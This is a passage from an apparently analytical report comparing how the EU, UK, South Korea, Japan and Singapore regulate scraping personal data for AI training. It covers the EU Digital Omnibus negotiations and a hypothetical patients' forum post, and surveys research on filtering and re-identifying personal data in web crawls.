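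According to the law firms' descriptions of the guidelines, the developer also does not need to write a section 18 assessment for open pages. If the PDPC does require companies to record their purpose and how they reduce risks, as White reports, developers will have to document some of what a European assessment contains. The remaining difference would be that a European assessment also weighs the developer's interest against the data subject's.

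### Singapore's legitimate interests exception

Under the legitimate interests exception in Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, an organisation can use personal data without consent if its own or another person's legitimate interests outweigh any adverse effect on the individual. Before it starts, the organisation must identify the likely adverse effects and take reasonable measures to eliminate them, make them less likely or mitigate them. It then weighs any remaining adverse effect against the interest. It must also give people reasonable access to information about its use of the exception.

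The organisation's interest has to outweigh the adverse effect, so the exception does not apply when the two are of equal weight. On this point the exception is stricter than the wording of the GDPR but less strict than South Korea's law.

Developers who scrape open pages do not need this exception, but it could matter for pages that fail the four factors, such as the patients' forum. A developer would have a weak case for scraping that forum, because the barrier shows that the patients meant to address only one another, and exposing a diagnosis has a serious adverse effect. A developer with a narrow purpose that protects people could more easily rely on the exception. BSA cites earlier PDPC guidance under which a company may rely on legitimate interests to build a fraud-detection model.

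### How much certainty the exemptions provide

Exemptions let developers avoid a balancing assessment that a regulator might later reject. A Japanese developer that scrapes ordinary personal data and states its purpose faces much less of this risk than a European one, as does a developer in Singapore that scrapes only publicly accessible pages. Small companies benefit most because they are least able to afford lawyers to write the assessment. Clear rules also make it easier for outsiders to check compliance, though they need an archived copy of the page if the website has changed since the scraping.

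The exemptions no longer give certainty when the data is more sensitive or harder to access. In Japan, it is not yet clear which AI models will count as statistical creation, and a company planning a medical model today may have to wait until 2028 to use the exemption. In Singapore, a developer that wants to use posts from behind a login has to weigh four factors without knowing how much each one counts. This puts it in much the same position as a European developer, except that it has to judge how public the data is.

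### Low risk, and models that memorize

The other argument for exemptions, on which Japan's exemption depends, is that training does little harm to any one person because the developer is interested in patterns across millions of pages. Statistics illustrate the argument's appeal. If a researcher publishes the average age of heart surgery patients in Osaka, no reader can identify a particular patient from that figure.

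A language model mostly learns in a similar way, but it can also memorize. If someone typed the club member's name and the model produced the news of her surgery, it would be acting as a record about her, however many other pages it was trained on. The PPC has taken the view, in published answers to questions about the Act that predate the amendment, that a trained model's parameters are not personal data as long as they no longer correspond to a particular individual. By that standard, a model that can reproduce the news of her surgery should not be treated like a table of averages.

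A developer could reply that the exemption concerns the purpose of using the data, and that it trains to learn general patterns, with memorization a side effect it tries to prevent. This is persuasive for a model that reads X-rays or translates medical reports, but less so for a general chatbot, whose users expect it to know who a minister is and what she has done. The chatbot's developer wants the model to retain facts about particular people, and statistics do not contain such facts.

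The PPC could resolve much of this in its rules, because a developer that trains its own model needs the exemption only for sensitive data. The minister's career is ordinary personal data, which the developer can collect anyway. The PPC could therefore let general chatbots qualify, provided that the developer tests whether the model reproduces sensitive facts about identifiable people and corrects it if it does. Without that condition, training could count as "statistical" because of the developer's intention, even if the model reproduced such facts.

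The ban on passing on data could also affect developers that publish their models for download. If a model contains retrievable sensitive data, anyone who downloads it receives that data. The PPC could treat publication as a forbidden disclosure, which would expose the developer to a surcharge if the other conditions were met. Developers that keep their models on their own servers would face this question only when a model produced the data in an answer.

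Singapore's exception rests on the data already being public, so that a model that repeats it reveals no secret, and not on training being statistical. The PDPC is more cautious about data that companies collect from their own customers. Companies must explicitly tell customers that they will use the data for AI training and obtain consent, unless another exception applies. The PDPC's reasons are that generative models could expose sensitive data or allow someone to reconstruct it, and that the data can be difficult to remove once a model has trained on it (Lee, 2026, *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models*).

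Scraped data is just as hard to remove from a trained model. While the club's news item is online, the model adds little to what a search would find. If the club takes the page down at the member's request, search engines will eventually drop it, but a model that memorized it may retain it. The PDPC encourages developers to remove personal data from their datasets before the next training run, filter outputs in the meantime, and adopt better removal techniques as these mature.

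## Objections that the test cannot be met or is too strict

Privacy campaigners and the technology industry agree that developers cannot yet reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. Campaigners conclude that developers should not train on data they scraped without people's knowledge, while industry groups conclude that regulators should accept other remedies, such as output filters. Since November 2025 the EU institutions have been arguing over whether to write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR.

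### Why critics say indiscriminate scraping fails

ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), an analysis by a privacy practitioner, argues that developers who scrape the open web are often unwilling or practically unable to inform the people whose data they collect. People generally do not expect anyone to train a model on their data, which weighs against the developer at the balancing stage. After training, the right to object is largely theoretical, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from the model.

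Safeguards such as opt-outs and deletion on request cannot make up for a failed balancing test if nobody knows to use them. If people find out only when a chatbot repeats information about them, the developer has already trained the model. On this argument, an indiscriminate crawl fails the test because of how crawling works, however careful the developer's written assessment is. Since developers have no other realistic legal basis, they could not lawfully train on the open web as a whole.

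The privacy group noyb has also challenged Meta over AI training. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, noyb (2026) objects that the EU governments' proposal would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data that people entered decades ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The same objection applies to scraping under current law, since a crawler collects old posts as well as new ones.

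Some critics think developers can pass the test. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, accepts that legitimate interest can be a suitable basis for AI when developers apply the three-part test correctly. The EDPB's example of a text model trained on content that people published themselves shows how a developer might do so. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against crawling everything than against crawling selectively. The pause before training that the EDPB suggests would also help people who already know that a website mentions them.

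### Why industry says the test is too strict

Developers complain that they cannot know in advance whether they will pass the test. Barczentewicz (2026) makes this case in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre critical of much EU digital regulation. He argues that the EDPB deliberately left the main questions about AI unresolved in its 2024 Opinion, which gave national authorities broad discretion.

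Developers also have difficulty challenging the guidance. When Meta contested an EDPB opinion on charging users who refuse tracking, the EU's General Court dismissed the case because the opinion had no binding legal effects. Meta's appeal is pending. Under the court's reasoning, a developer that thinks the EDPB has misread the GDPR may have to train its model, wait for an authority to act against it, and then go to court. Barczentewicz wants courts to be able to review such guidance and regulators to assess whether it is proportionate.

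Differences between countries add to the cost. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) represents small software developers. Its submission to Singapore's regulator, *PDPC Consultation on Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), argues that its members cannot maintain a separate compliance system for each jurisdiction, and asks Singapore to accept largely the same notices and records that they use elsewhere. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by ETUCE, which represents education unions, objects on students' behalf that member states interpret the GDPR differently, so students do not receive the same protection everywhere.

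ACT also argues that some demands do not work at web scale. It opposed the PDPC's proposal that developers notify each website before getting past its barriers, because a small developer may draw on many sources. It preferred having developers follow machine-readable signals such as robots.txt. On access and correction, it asked the PDPC to accept that correcting or suppressing data in a model's output can be reasonable when retraining or unlearning is infeasible or too expensive.

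These requests concern Singapore, where a developer that scrapes open pages does not have to pass a balancing test, so the difficulty of removing data comes from the technology as well as from the European test. ACT also holds that duties should grow with risk, and that a small company adjusting a model on a modest dataset poses less risk than a company training on the whole internet. A developer that accepts this principle can hardly use the size of its crawl as a reason for lighter duties.

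ACT also wants model providers to give their business customers information such as measured rates of personal data leakage. Its small members need this because they cannot examine the models themselves. Campaigners cannot examine them either, but ACT asks for disclosure to customers, not to the public.

### Facts and value judgements

Several of the campaigners' claims can be tested against evidence. Surveys could measure how many people expect developers to train on what they or others post about them. Developers' records could show how many people object, and how many do so before training begins. Tests could show how much personal data a finished model reproduces and whether unlearning removes it. If models retained almost nothing about private individuals, the campaigners' case would be much weaker.

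No test can show whether a developer wrongs the club member by copying the news of her operation if no model ever repeats it. The answer depends on whether loss of control is a harm in itself or whether only disclosure and misuse count. Evidence also cannot determine whether a company's profit, or a benefit to millions of users, justifies using information about a person who never agreed to it.

The industry's case depends instead on whether wide crawls produce noticeably better models than narrow or licensed ones, whether differences between regulators impose heavy costs, and whether output filters block most of the personal data a model would otherwise reveal. Researchers can test all three. The models trained on openly licensed text provide some evidence about the first, although they are much smaller than today's leading models. ACT gives no figures for its members' compliance costs.

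The industry makes a value judgement about who should bear the consequences when a safeguard is technically impossible. ACT would let the developer use the best available substitute. A campaigner can reply that a company should get permission before doing something it cannot undo. Better unlearning would make this disagreement less important, but until then both sides can accept the same test results and still disagree. Barczentewicz also makes a judgement about democracy, that legislators rather than regulators should settle such questions.

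Both sides claim that their position would help smaller companies. noyb argues that looser rules favour US corporations, because most European companies lack comparable data and capital. ACT argues that small developers suffer most when they lose access to diverse data. Both claims can be true because they concern different data. Meta's archive of users' posts is largely closed to its rivals, so a rule that lets companies use all personal data for AI would help Meta most. Public web pages are also available to newcomers, so a strict rule on scraping could hurt them more than it would hurt a company with its own archive.

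### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, published on 19 November 2025, is a proposal to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Commission called the amendments technical and said they would preserve the existing standard of protection for fundamental rights.

The proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would have confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to develop and operate AI. It would also have required data minimisation and transparency, and given people an unconditional right to object. The proposal was stricter than the current GDPR in this last respect, because people could have objected without giving grounds relating to their own situation.

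Article 9(2)(k) would have created an exception for sensitive data in AI training, but only for data the developer did not need for its purpose. The developer would have had to avoid collecting such data and erase any it found. If erasure took disproportionate effort, the developer would have had to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

Under this exception, a developer would no longer have to argue, as the EDPB's draft guidelines require, that it resembles a search engine. If it had tried to filter out health data but missed the news of the heart surgery, it could rely on the exception, though it would still have to pass the balancing test. ztfr.eu criticises the proposal for leaving "disproportionate effort" undefined. Without a definition, the developer would be the first to decide when erasing data takes too much effort.

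### The regulators' answer and the spring deletion

In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered a specific provision on legitimate interest unnecessary. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, this was because the 2024 Opinion already accepts that basis in some cases. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the two bodies welcomed the exception for sensitive data, subject to conditions. They most sharply criticised a separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged legislators not to adopt.

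Barczentewicz objects that developers cannot tell when they will succeed in relying on legitimate interest. The regulators were right that developers could already rely on it, but that does not answer this objection.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, then dropped Article 88c. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a 17 April note from Cyprus, then the Council's chair, agrees with the regulators that the article would add no legal certainty. It also lists several governments' concerns. They objected, as Latvia had in March, that a rule for one technology would contradict the GDPR's principle of applying equally to all technologies. They were also concerned that singling out one legal basis could make developers less careful about choosing the right one, and that the unconditional right to object might be hard to implement, partly for technical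 reasons.

The last concern is an argument against the right to object based on the difficulty of honouring objections, so it supports the campaigners' factual claim. Governments could instead have kept the right for the period before training, when a developer can still delete the data.

Deleting Article 88c left Article 6(1)(f) unchanged, so developers could rely on legitimate interest as before. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* therefore overstated the change. According to Barczentewicz, the May version moved much of Article 88c into a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence interpretation but is not binding. In his view, developers lost a clearer legal basis and data subjects lost an unconditional right to object. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv also calls the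 Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

### The October reversal

Ireland took over the presidency in July, and on 21 September noyb published a leaked Irish draft that put the AI clause back into the main text as Article 88bis. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes criticism that Ireland could not mediate neutrally because it hosts the European headquarters of many technology companies. A researcher at an Irish policy institute replied that Ireland's position reflected a wider division in the EU, and Germany and other large countries informally supported the idea. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

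| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, spring 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c | A recital | Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The ordinary GDPR right | The ordinary GDPR right |
| Sensitive data in training | Erase unless this takes disproportionate effort | Incidental and residual data only; erase unless impossible or manifestly disproportionate | Incidental and residual data only; erase unless technically impossible, then keep it out of outputs and from third parties |

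The governments restored the clause that developers wanted, but not the unconditional right that the Commission had paired with it. Barczentewicz, who supports the clause, had asked Parliament to restore both.

noyb reads the October text as making the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. The article's reference to Article 6(1)(f) fits better with KIberblick's reading that the balancing test remains. noyb is on firmer ground when it argues that the safeguards the Council mentions, the ordinary right to object and the duty to take technical and organisational measures, would apply anyway.

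ETUCE makes a more careful argument than noyb. It fears that the article would create a presumption that AI development has significant value for society, which would tilt the balancing against students and teachers. This could happen even if the wording of the test did not change. The current GDPR mentions direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest only in a recital, so an article on AI would give AI development more prominence than direct marketing has. The effect would depend on whether authorities and courts took the article to settle only the purpose part of the test or also to add weight to the developer's side of the balance.

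Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany had wanted an impact assessment and different rules on cookies. Its vote was therefore not against the AI clause, which noyb lists Germany as supporting. The governments also want the Commission to report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies, a concern that ACT shares.

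Opposition to the proposal extends beyond campaigners. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports on a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent. The survey covers only one industry in one country. The GDPR also already permits this practice when a developer passes the legitimate interest test, so the survey shows discontent with current law as much as with the amendment.

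Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its position, probably in February 2027. Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the reform. Marina Kaljurand, who leads the civil liberties committee's work on it, has warned that special rules letting AI systems process sensitive data to detect bias would end the GDPR's technological neutrality. Some groups on the right want the reform to go further. Until the EU adopts a final text, the existing test applies and developers cannot use the proposed exception for sensitive data.

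## One forum post under the five sets of rules

Clara Tan, an invented patient, belongs to an online forum for people with diabetes. She writes a post under her full name about her blood sugar falling dangerously low during a meeting. Anyone can join the forum for free by giving a name and an email address, but only members can read the posts. The forum uses its robots.txt file to disallow AI crawlers. A company ignores the file, opens an account for its scraper and copies the post to train a general chatbot.

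In each case below, Tan and the company are in the same jurisdiction. The company may also have broken the forum's terms of use or a criminal law on access to computers, but this section covers only data protection law.

### Where the company would probably lose

In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR probably decides the case, because the post concerns Tan's health. The company needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legitimate interest. It could argue that she manifestly made the post public, since anyone can join the forum, but she was writing for other patients. It could also invoke the limited leeway that the EDPB draws from the search-engine ruling, but that covers only sensitive data collected despite a developer's precautions. One of those precautions is to leave out sites that by their nature contain such data, as a diabetes forum does.

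The company would also struggle with the balancing test, because the forum had refused crawlers and Tan had written behind a login. The scraping is very probably unlawful. Some doubt remains because the company could argue that open membership makes the post public, and because the EDPB's guidelines are still a draft.

The UK has the same Article 9, but its regulator, the ICO, gives the company less help. It warns developers not to rely on search-engine rulings and says that "incidental" processing of personal data is still processing. The company would therefore have to show that Tan manifestly made the post public. If it succeeded, it would still have to explain why a general chatbot needed this forum and could not use another source. The scraping is probably unlawful, though it is less clear than in the EU how much the forum's refusal counts, because the ICO's 2024 analysis of the lawful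 basis does not mention robots.txt.

In South Korea, the company first has to show that the post counts as public under the PIPC's guide, which is unclear for a forum that accepts everyone but shows its posts only to members. In its 2025 guidelines, the PIPC also tells developers to leave out content that its publisher has marked against scraping, and the robots.txt file probably counts as such a marking. It is fairly certain that the company would lose even if it won both arguments, because legitimate interest alone does not cover health data and Tan never gave separate consent. It is less certain that the PIPC would punish a company that deleted the health details before training, since its guidelines tell developers to do that.

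### Where the company would probably win

Japan's Act requires consent to collect someone's medical history, unless that person made it public. Tan published the post herself, so the company can argue that this exception applies, which it could not argue for the cycling club's member. The company must state its purpose and show that a post behind free registration is public. The forum's robots.txt file is not a stated factor in either requirement. The scraping is probably lawful, but it is unclear whether a members' forum counts as public, and the company may have obtained the post by deceit if it opened the account by posing as a patient.

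The 2026 amendment, which takes full effect by July 2028, hardly changes the answer. It gives the company a second route, the exemption for statistical creation, if the chatbot qualifies and the company publishes its plan. But that route also requires the post to be public already. The amendment matters more when someone else published the health data, as in the cycling club's case.

In Singapore, the outcome depends on the exception for publicly available data. Drew Network Asia gives the definition as data generally available to the public that people can obtain "with few or no restrictions". The June draft's example of a large forum that anyone may join favours the company. Tan can reply that this forum is smaller and meant for patients. Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) also reports that data behind registration requirements may not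 qualify under the final guidance. The scraping is probably lawful, but this is the least certain of the five answers.

Because its position is arguable, the company should write down its reasoning. If the PDPC rejected that reasoning, the company would normally need consent based on a notice that mentions AI training. The forum could ask its members for that consent, but Stephenson Harwood points out that an organisation cannot make it a condition of service unless the service reasonably needs it.

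### Changing one fact at a time

If Tan had published the same text on her own open blog, with no robots.txt file, the answer in the EU and the UK could change. She would find it much harder to argue that she had not manifestly made the information public, and under the EDPB's rule of thumb she would be more likely to expect its reuse. A developer with good safeguards could pass the balancing test, though a British one would still have to explain why it needed the blog. In South Korea the post would clearly be public, but the company would still lack separate consent for the health data. Japan and Singapore would almost certainly allow the scraping. South Korea would therefore become the strictest of the five, based on the wording of its Act.

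If Tan stayed on the forum but wrote only about a good hotel near the annual conference, the result would change most in South Korea. If the post counts as public, the company could rely on legitimate interest there, and safeguards might make that interest clearly prevail. Her name on a diabetes forum still suggests that she has diabetes, but according to the ICO, Article 9 covers such an inference only if the developer intends to make it. A British developer might therefore face only the three-part test. In the EU, the developer should still skip the forum because of its robots.txt file. In Japan, it would no longer matter whether the post was public, since a stated purpose is enough for ordinary data. The result in Singapore would stay the same.

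A post by a fifteen-year-old would strengthen the case against the company in the EU and the UK, where the legal basis specifically mentions children. The EDPB tells developers to exclude sites mainly used by minors, but that advice would not cover a forum for patients of all ages. In the UK, the coming statutory code must include a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter expects the code to become the ICO's benchmark for good practice, and puts the maximum fine for AI-related breaches at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In South Korea, a child's limited ability to foresee the use would count in the balancing test. Japan's amendment will let a child under 16 demand that the company stop using their data without first showing a breach. In Singapore, the child's age would matter mainly under the requirement that a reasonable person consider the purpose appropriate.

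Finally, suppose the company never visited the forum but found the post in a crawl dataset that another organisation published. An ordinary crawler does not log in, so perhaps the forum was once open, or a member copied the post elsewhere. Under the EDPB's draft, the company needs its own legal basis before it reuses the data. The EDPB also recommends that the company tell people how to contact the original scraper and under what conditions the scraper collected the data. A text file may not show whether the page once had a login or a robots.txt file, so the company might have to ask the scraper.

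Taking the post from a public dataset would weaken the company's case in Japan and strengthen it in Singapore. In Japan, the organisation that compiled the dataset generally needs consent to pass personal data on, and a public download does not normally come with the written agreement that the new exemption requires. In Singapore, the company could cite the dataset to show that anyone can get the post without restriction, which is one of the four factors. South Korea's guide lists Common Crawl as public data, so a dataset would help the company there too, though not with the health details.

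### The rules side by side

The table returns to the original post, behind a login and with a robots.txt file that refuses AI crawlers.

| | EU | UK | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely result | Very probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful, before and after the amendment | Probably lawful, but least certain |
| Legal route | Legitimate interest and an Article 9 exception | The same | Legitimate interest, plus separate consent for health data | Stated purpose and the exception for data she made public; later also statistical creation | Exception for publicly available data |
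| Who carries the burden | Developer | Developer, including why other sources will not do | Developer, whose interest must clearly prevail | Developer, for the exception it uses | Developer, if the PDPC asks |
| Effect of a login | Lowers expectations of scraping | Weakens the claim that she made the post public | May take the post outside the guide | Makes it less clear that the post is public | Depends on four factors; free registration may not be enough |
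| Effect of robots.txt | Developer should leave the site out | None stated in the ICO's 2024 analysis | Developer should leave out content marked against scraping | None stated | Probably not a barrier |
| Sensitive data | Prohibition with exceptions, and some leeway for what filters miss | Prohibition with exceptions | Separate consent | Consent, unless she or a listed publisher made it public; later also statistical creation | No separate rule |
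| Opt-out | Right to object on personal grounds | The same | Right to have processing suspended | Usually only after a breach; easier for under-16s after the amendment | No consent to withdraw; publishers can set up a barrier |
| Record | Written balancing assessment | The same, plus an impact assessment | Written assessment advisable | Published purpose; later a published plan for statistical creation | Written reasoning if public status is arguable |

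What the developer has to prove also varies by jurisdiction, which the rows on burden don't show. In Japan and Singapore, it has to prove facts about the post, such as who published it and who could open it, but it doesn't have to prove that its chatbot matters more than Tan's privacy.

### What people expect when they publish

The five regimes differ most in how much weight they give to what Tan could reasonably expect. Her expectations can decide the balancing test in the EU and the UK, and in South Korea the developer has to consider whether she could foresee the use. They have no direct role under Japan's rules for ordinary data. Singapore looks mainly at how easily the public can reach the post, and the forum's view does not settle that either. BSA opposed the notification step in Singapore's June draft because it could let the website's operator decide, in effect, whether the exception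 applied.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) offers some evidence of what people think. It draws on social media comments about harms from AI and has a category for violations of consent over training data. One commenter had only just learned of a partnership between an AI company and a platform, and wrote that the company had trained on users' posts for two years under it. Another was trying to keep messages out of AI training and said the platform wanted screenshots showing that its models held the commenter's personal information. These people had accounts with the platforms, so a patient with no connection to a scraper would probably know even less. But people who are content with AI training have little reason to complain about it, so we cannot tell from the comments how common the surprise is.

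A survey can reach people who would never complain, but its wording determines what it measures. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. The answers show what people would permit, which can differ from what they expect. Tan might answer no and still expect companies to do it, or answer yes and be surprised to find her own post in a dataset. The question also uses social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples, so a regulator can learn little from the answers about a patients' forum. The comparison with practitioners is still useful, because developers write the first assessment of what the public expects and may take their colleagues' views as typical.

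Most participants in the PIPC's online discussion ranked clear notice and the ability to refuse above prior consent. This shows which conditions people might accept but, like the earlier evidence, it does not show whether they expect the training.

Regulators could measure expectations more directly. They could show randomly chosen people different versions of Tan's page, with or without a login, a notice about crawlers or a health detail, and ask how likely it is that an AI company will copy it. They could ask separately whether that would be acceptable. If they varied one feature at a time, they could see which differences between the EDPB's two example platforms change expectations. They could also test the EDPB's rule of thumb about people who publish their own data.

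Measuring people's expectations would be a poor sole basis for the law, because developers can change them. If every company scraped forums and newspapers reported it, most people would come to expect it, and the balancing test would protect them less as the practice spread. The ICO avoids this by refusing to treat common practice as proof of reasonable expectations. The word "reasonable" also leaves room for a regulator to say that patients should be able to talk to one another without expecting a scraper, even if a survey found that they do expect one.

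A sensible division of labour would have researchers measure what people know and regulators decide which expectations the law should protect. Regulators already make factual claims, for example that people may know others reuse their posts, and they could support these with surveys. Developers could use the same surveys in their assessments instead of asserting what the public expects.

Old posts are harder to assess. The EDPB says the age of data is one reason informing each person may take disproportionate effort, and its example involves pages up to 20 years old. But the people who wrote those pages had the least reason to expect AI training. If Tan had written her post in 2010, a survey today could not establish what she expected then. The regulator would have to judge that itself, and would have good reason to conclude that she did not expect a company to train a chatbot on her post.

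## Filtering personal data out of a web crawl

Once a scraper has copied someone's forum post, filtering is the developer's last chance to keep it out of the training data. Regulators in all five jurisdictions ask for or encourage filtering. A filter's performance is measured by its recall, the share of the personal data that it finds, and its precision, the share of its finds that are personal data. A filter with low recall leaves personal data in the dataset, and one with low precision damages the dataset by masking harmless numbers or deleting useful pages.

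### Excluding whole sites

A developer can use a list of web addresses to skip sites, which takes almost no computation because no software has to read the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes using such a list to remove adult sites.

Filtering out personal data by type of site works when the type predicts what is on the site, as with a forum for people with diabetes, but often it doesn't. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. When they looked for data about children, the sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids yielded mostly toys and cartoons, while the images of children's birth certificates and passports often came from news articles and blogs.

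Excluding a site also fails to remove copies of its content posted elsewhere. The auditors confirmed 168 résumés of real people, and 134 of these came from three image-hosting services. They traced one document with a US Social Security number to a social media account in the owner's name, but the copy in CommonPool came from another site, so excluding the social network would not have kept it out.

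### Matching patterns

A regular expression describes a pattern of text, such as some characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. Software can search trillions of words for such patterns with little computation, so the makers of large datasets rely on them. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model built for legal compliance, adds international bank account numbers to the email and IP addresses that FineWeb masks, and calls its approach "best-effort". *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web dataset, has a longer list that includes passport numbers, phone numbers and street addresses.

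A longer list of patterns is not always better, because some patterns are much less accurate than others. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran two sets of patterns over the Pile, an open dataset of 383 billion tokens, and checked 1,750 matches by hand. Almost none of the phone numbers that the older set found were real. Their own set did better, but they estimate that only 278,000 of its 1.28 million matches for ordinary US phone numbers are genuine, compared with 12.6 million of its 16.4 million matches for email addresses. Many ten-digit strings look like phone numbers, including 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which starts with a Dallas area code.

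This may explain why FineWeb does not remove phone numbers. *EngGPT2* (2026) used the multilingual version of FineWeb and warns that names and phone numbers may remain in it.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted pattern matches in several open datasets but left out many types of personal information because, unlike phone numbers, they have no standard format. Names and descriptions of illnesses present the same problem.

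### Detectors that read the context

A trained detector learns from labelled examples and can use the words around a string. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, detects eight categories of information, including names, addresses and phone numbers. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports recall of 98% on a standard benchmark. In a separate test on generated sentences, the filter found 92% of phone numbers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, 57% when the clue came after it, and 32% when there was no clue. Extracting the text of a web page can easily remove such clues, for instance by dropping a telephone icon.

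Uppala (2026, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*) tested the same tool on 32 benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means perfect precision and recall, it averaged 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. For names in Persian and Ukrainian text, it scored below 0.05. OpenAI's own results look much better, with recall of 86% in Arabic and 89% in Russian, but its tests used sentences written to contain personal data. Uppala's encyclopedic and news text probably names many public figures, whom OpenAI did not design the tool to mask. Neither test resembles a crawl, so a developer has to test the filter on its own pages.

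Missed names can expose people even in data that a company has tried to anonymise. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) examines search data that Google has to share under an EU competition law. Surnames are easy to miss because many are also ordinary words and people often type them without capitals. Some email addresses also got through, probably because joining a name to a birth year confused the detector. The researchers re-identified dozens of private individuals by combining the remaining names with other details in the searches.

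Large language models detect more personal data than Presidio, a widely used free detector from Microsoft. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports recall on the most sensitive items of 74% for GPT-4.1, 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Presidio. But Subramani and colleagues consider even Presidio too slow for a whole training dataset, and a large language model costs far more to run. Smaller detectors have improved but still miss a lot of personal data. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports recall of 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text.

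These percentages also depend on what the testers count as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabelled a common benchmark under its own definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples had the benchmark's original label but not the new one. For example, the benchmark labelled "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A regulator that receives a recall figure therefore also needs the definitions used to calculate it.

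### Classifiers for sensitive topics

A topic classifier judges a whole text instead of searching for a specific string, so it can in principle detect a description of an illness. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) built one around the categories of sensitive data in Japanese law in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*. They started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts, kept the 1.06 million in which software found a person's name, and used language models to label them. They then trained smaller, faster classifiers on 954 texts that revealed someone's medical history, disability or involvement in a crime, and about 8,600 that did not.

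The best of these classifiers scored above 95% on every measure when tested on held-back labelled data. Two people then read a sample of the texts that each classifier had flagged in the wider collection. Sensitive data appeared in fewer than half of the texts flagged by the best small classifier, under a quarter of those flagged by the fastest, and about 70% of those flagged by a large language model. Most of the false alarms were about medicine, crime or disability but revealed nothing sensitive about an identifiable person.

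The classifiers are much better at recognising a topic than at linking it to a person. A text about an illness contains sensitive data only if the ill person is identifiable, and the name may appear far from the illness. A news item wishing a named club member a quick recovery from heart surgery is easy to classify because the name and the illness are in the same sentence. In a long article that quotes a surgeon and later describes an anonymous patient, a classifier can easily link the illness to the wrong person. The method also misses people who are identifiable without a name, because the researchers selected only texts that contain names.

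Speed also restricts which classifier a developer can use. The researchers estimate that the fastest classifier could process their full collection of 184 million texts in a day on eight processor cores, while the best small one would need more than a month on eight graphics chips. They suggest using a fast classifier to narrow the collection and a better model to judge what is left. A developer could instead delete everything that the fastest classifier flags, but it would lose more than three harmless texts for every sensitive one. Those harmless texts might be the ones that a medical chatbot most needs.

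### Pseudonymisation and re-identification

Replacing the names on a page instead of deleting the page keeps most of the text's value for training and makes the model less likely to learn, for example, that a particular person had heart surgery. This only works for names that the detector finds, and language models have made it easier to identify people from the remaining text.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model with web search could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They gave the model a summary of each user's posts with names, links and account handles removed. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not hidden their identity, so most people who write under a pseudonym would be harder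 to identify.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested several ways of preventing AI models from identifying people in interviews. They generated 822 interviews based on real people whose identities they knew, then applied the protections to 143 whose subjects at least one model had identified. After Presidio masked names and similar details, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, leaving descriptions such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also fills the text with errors, and some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription mistakes. The people in this test had described themselves publicly online, so the rates would probably be lower for someone with little online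 presence.

Re-identifying someone in scraped text may not need a language model. As long as the cycling club's page is online, anyone with the masked sentence can search for its wording and may find the original, including the name. When Hong and colleagues published examples, they guarded against this by rewriting the captions and checking that a search did not return the originals.

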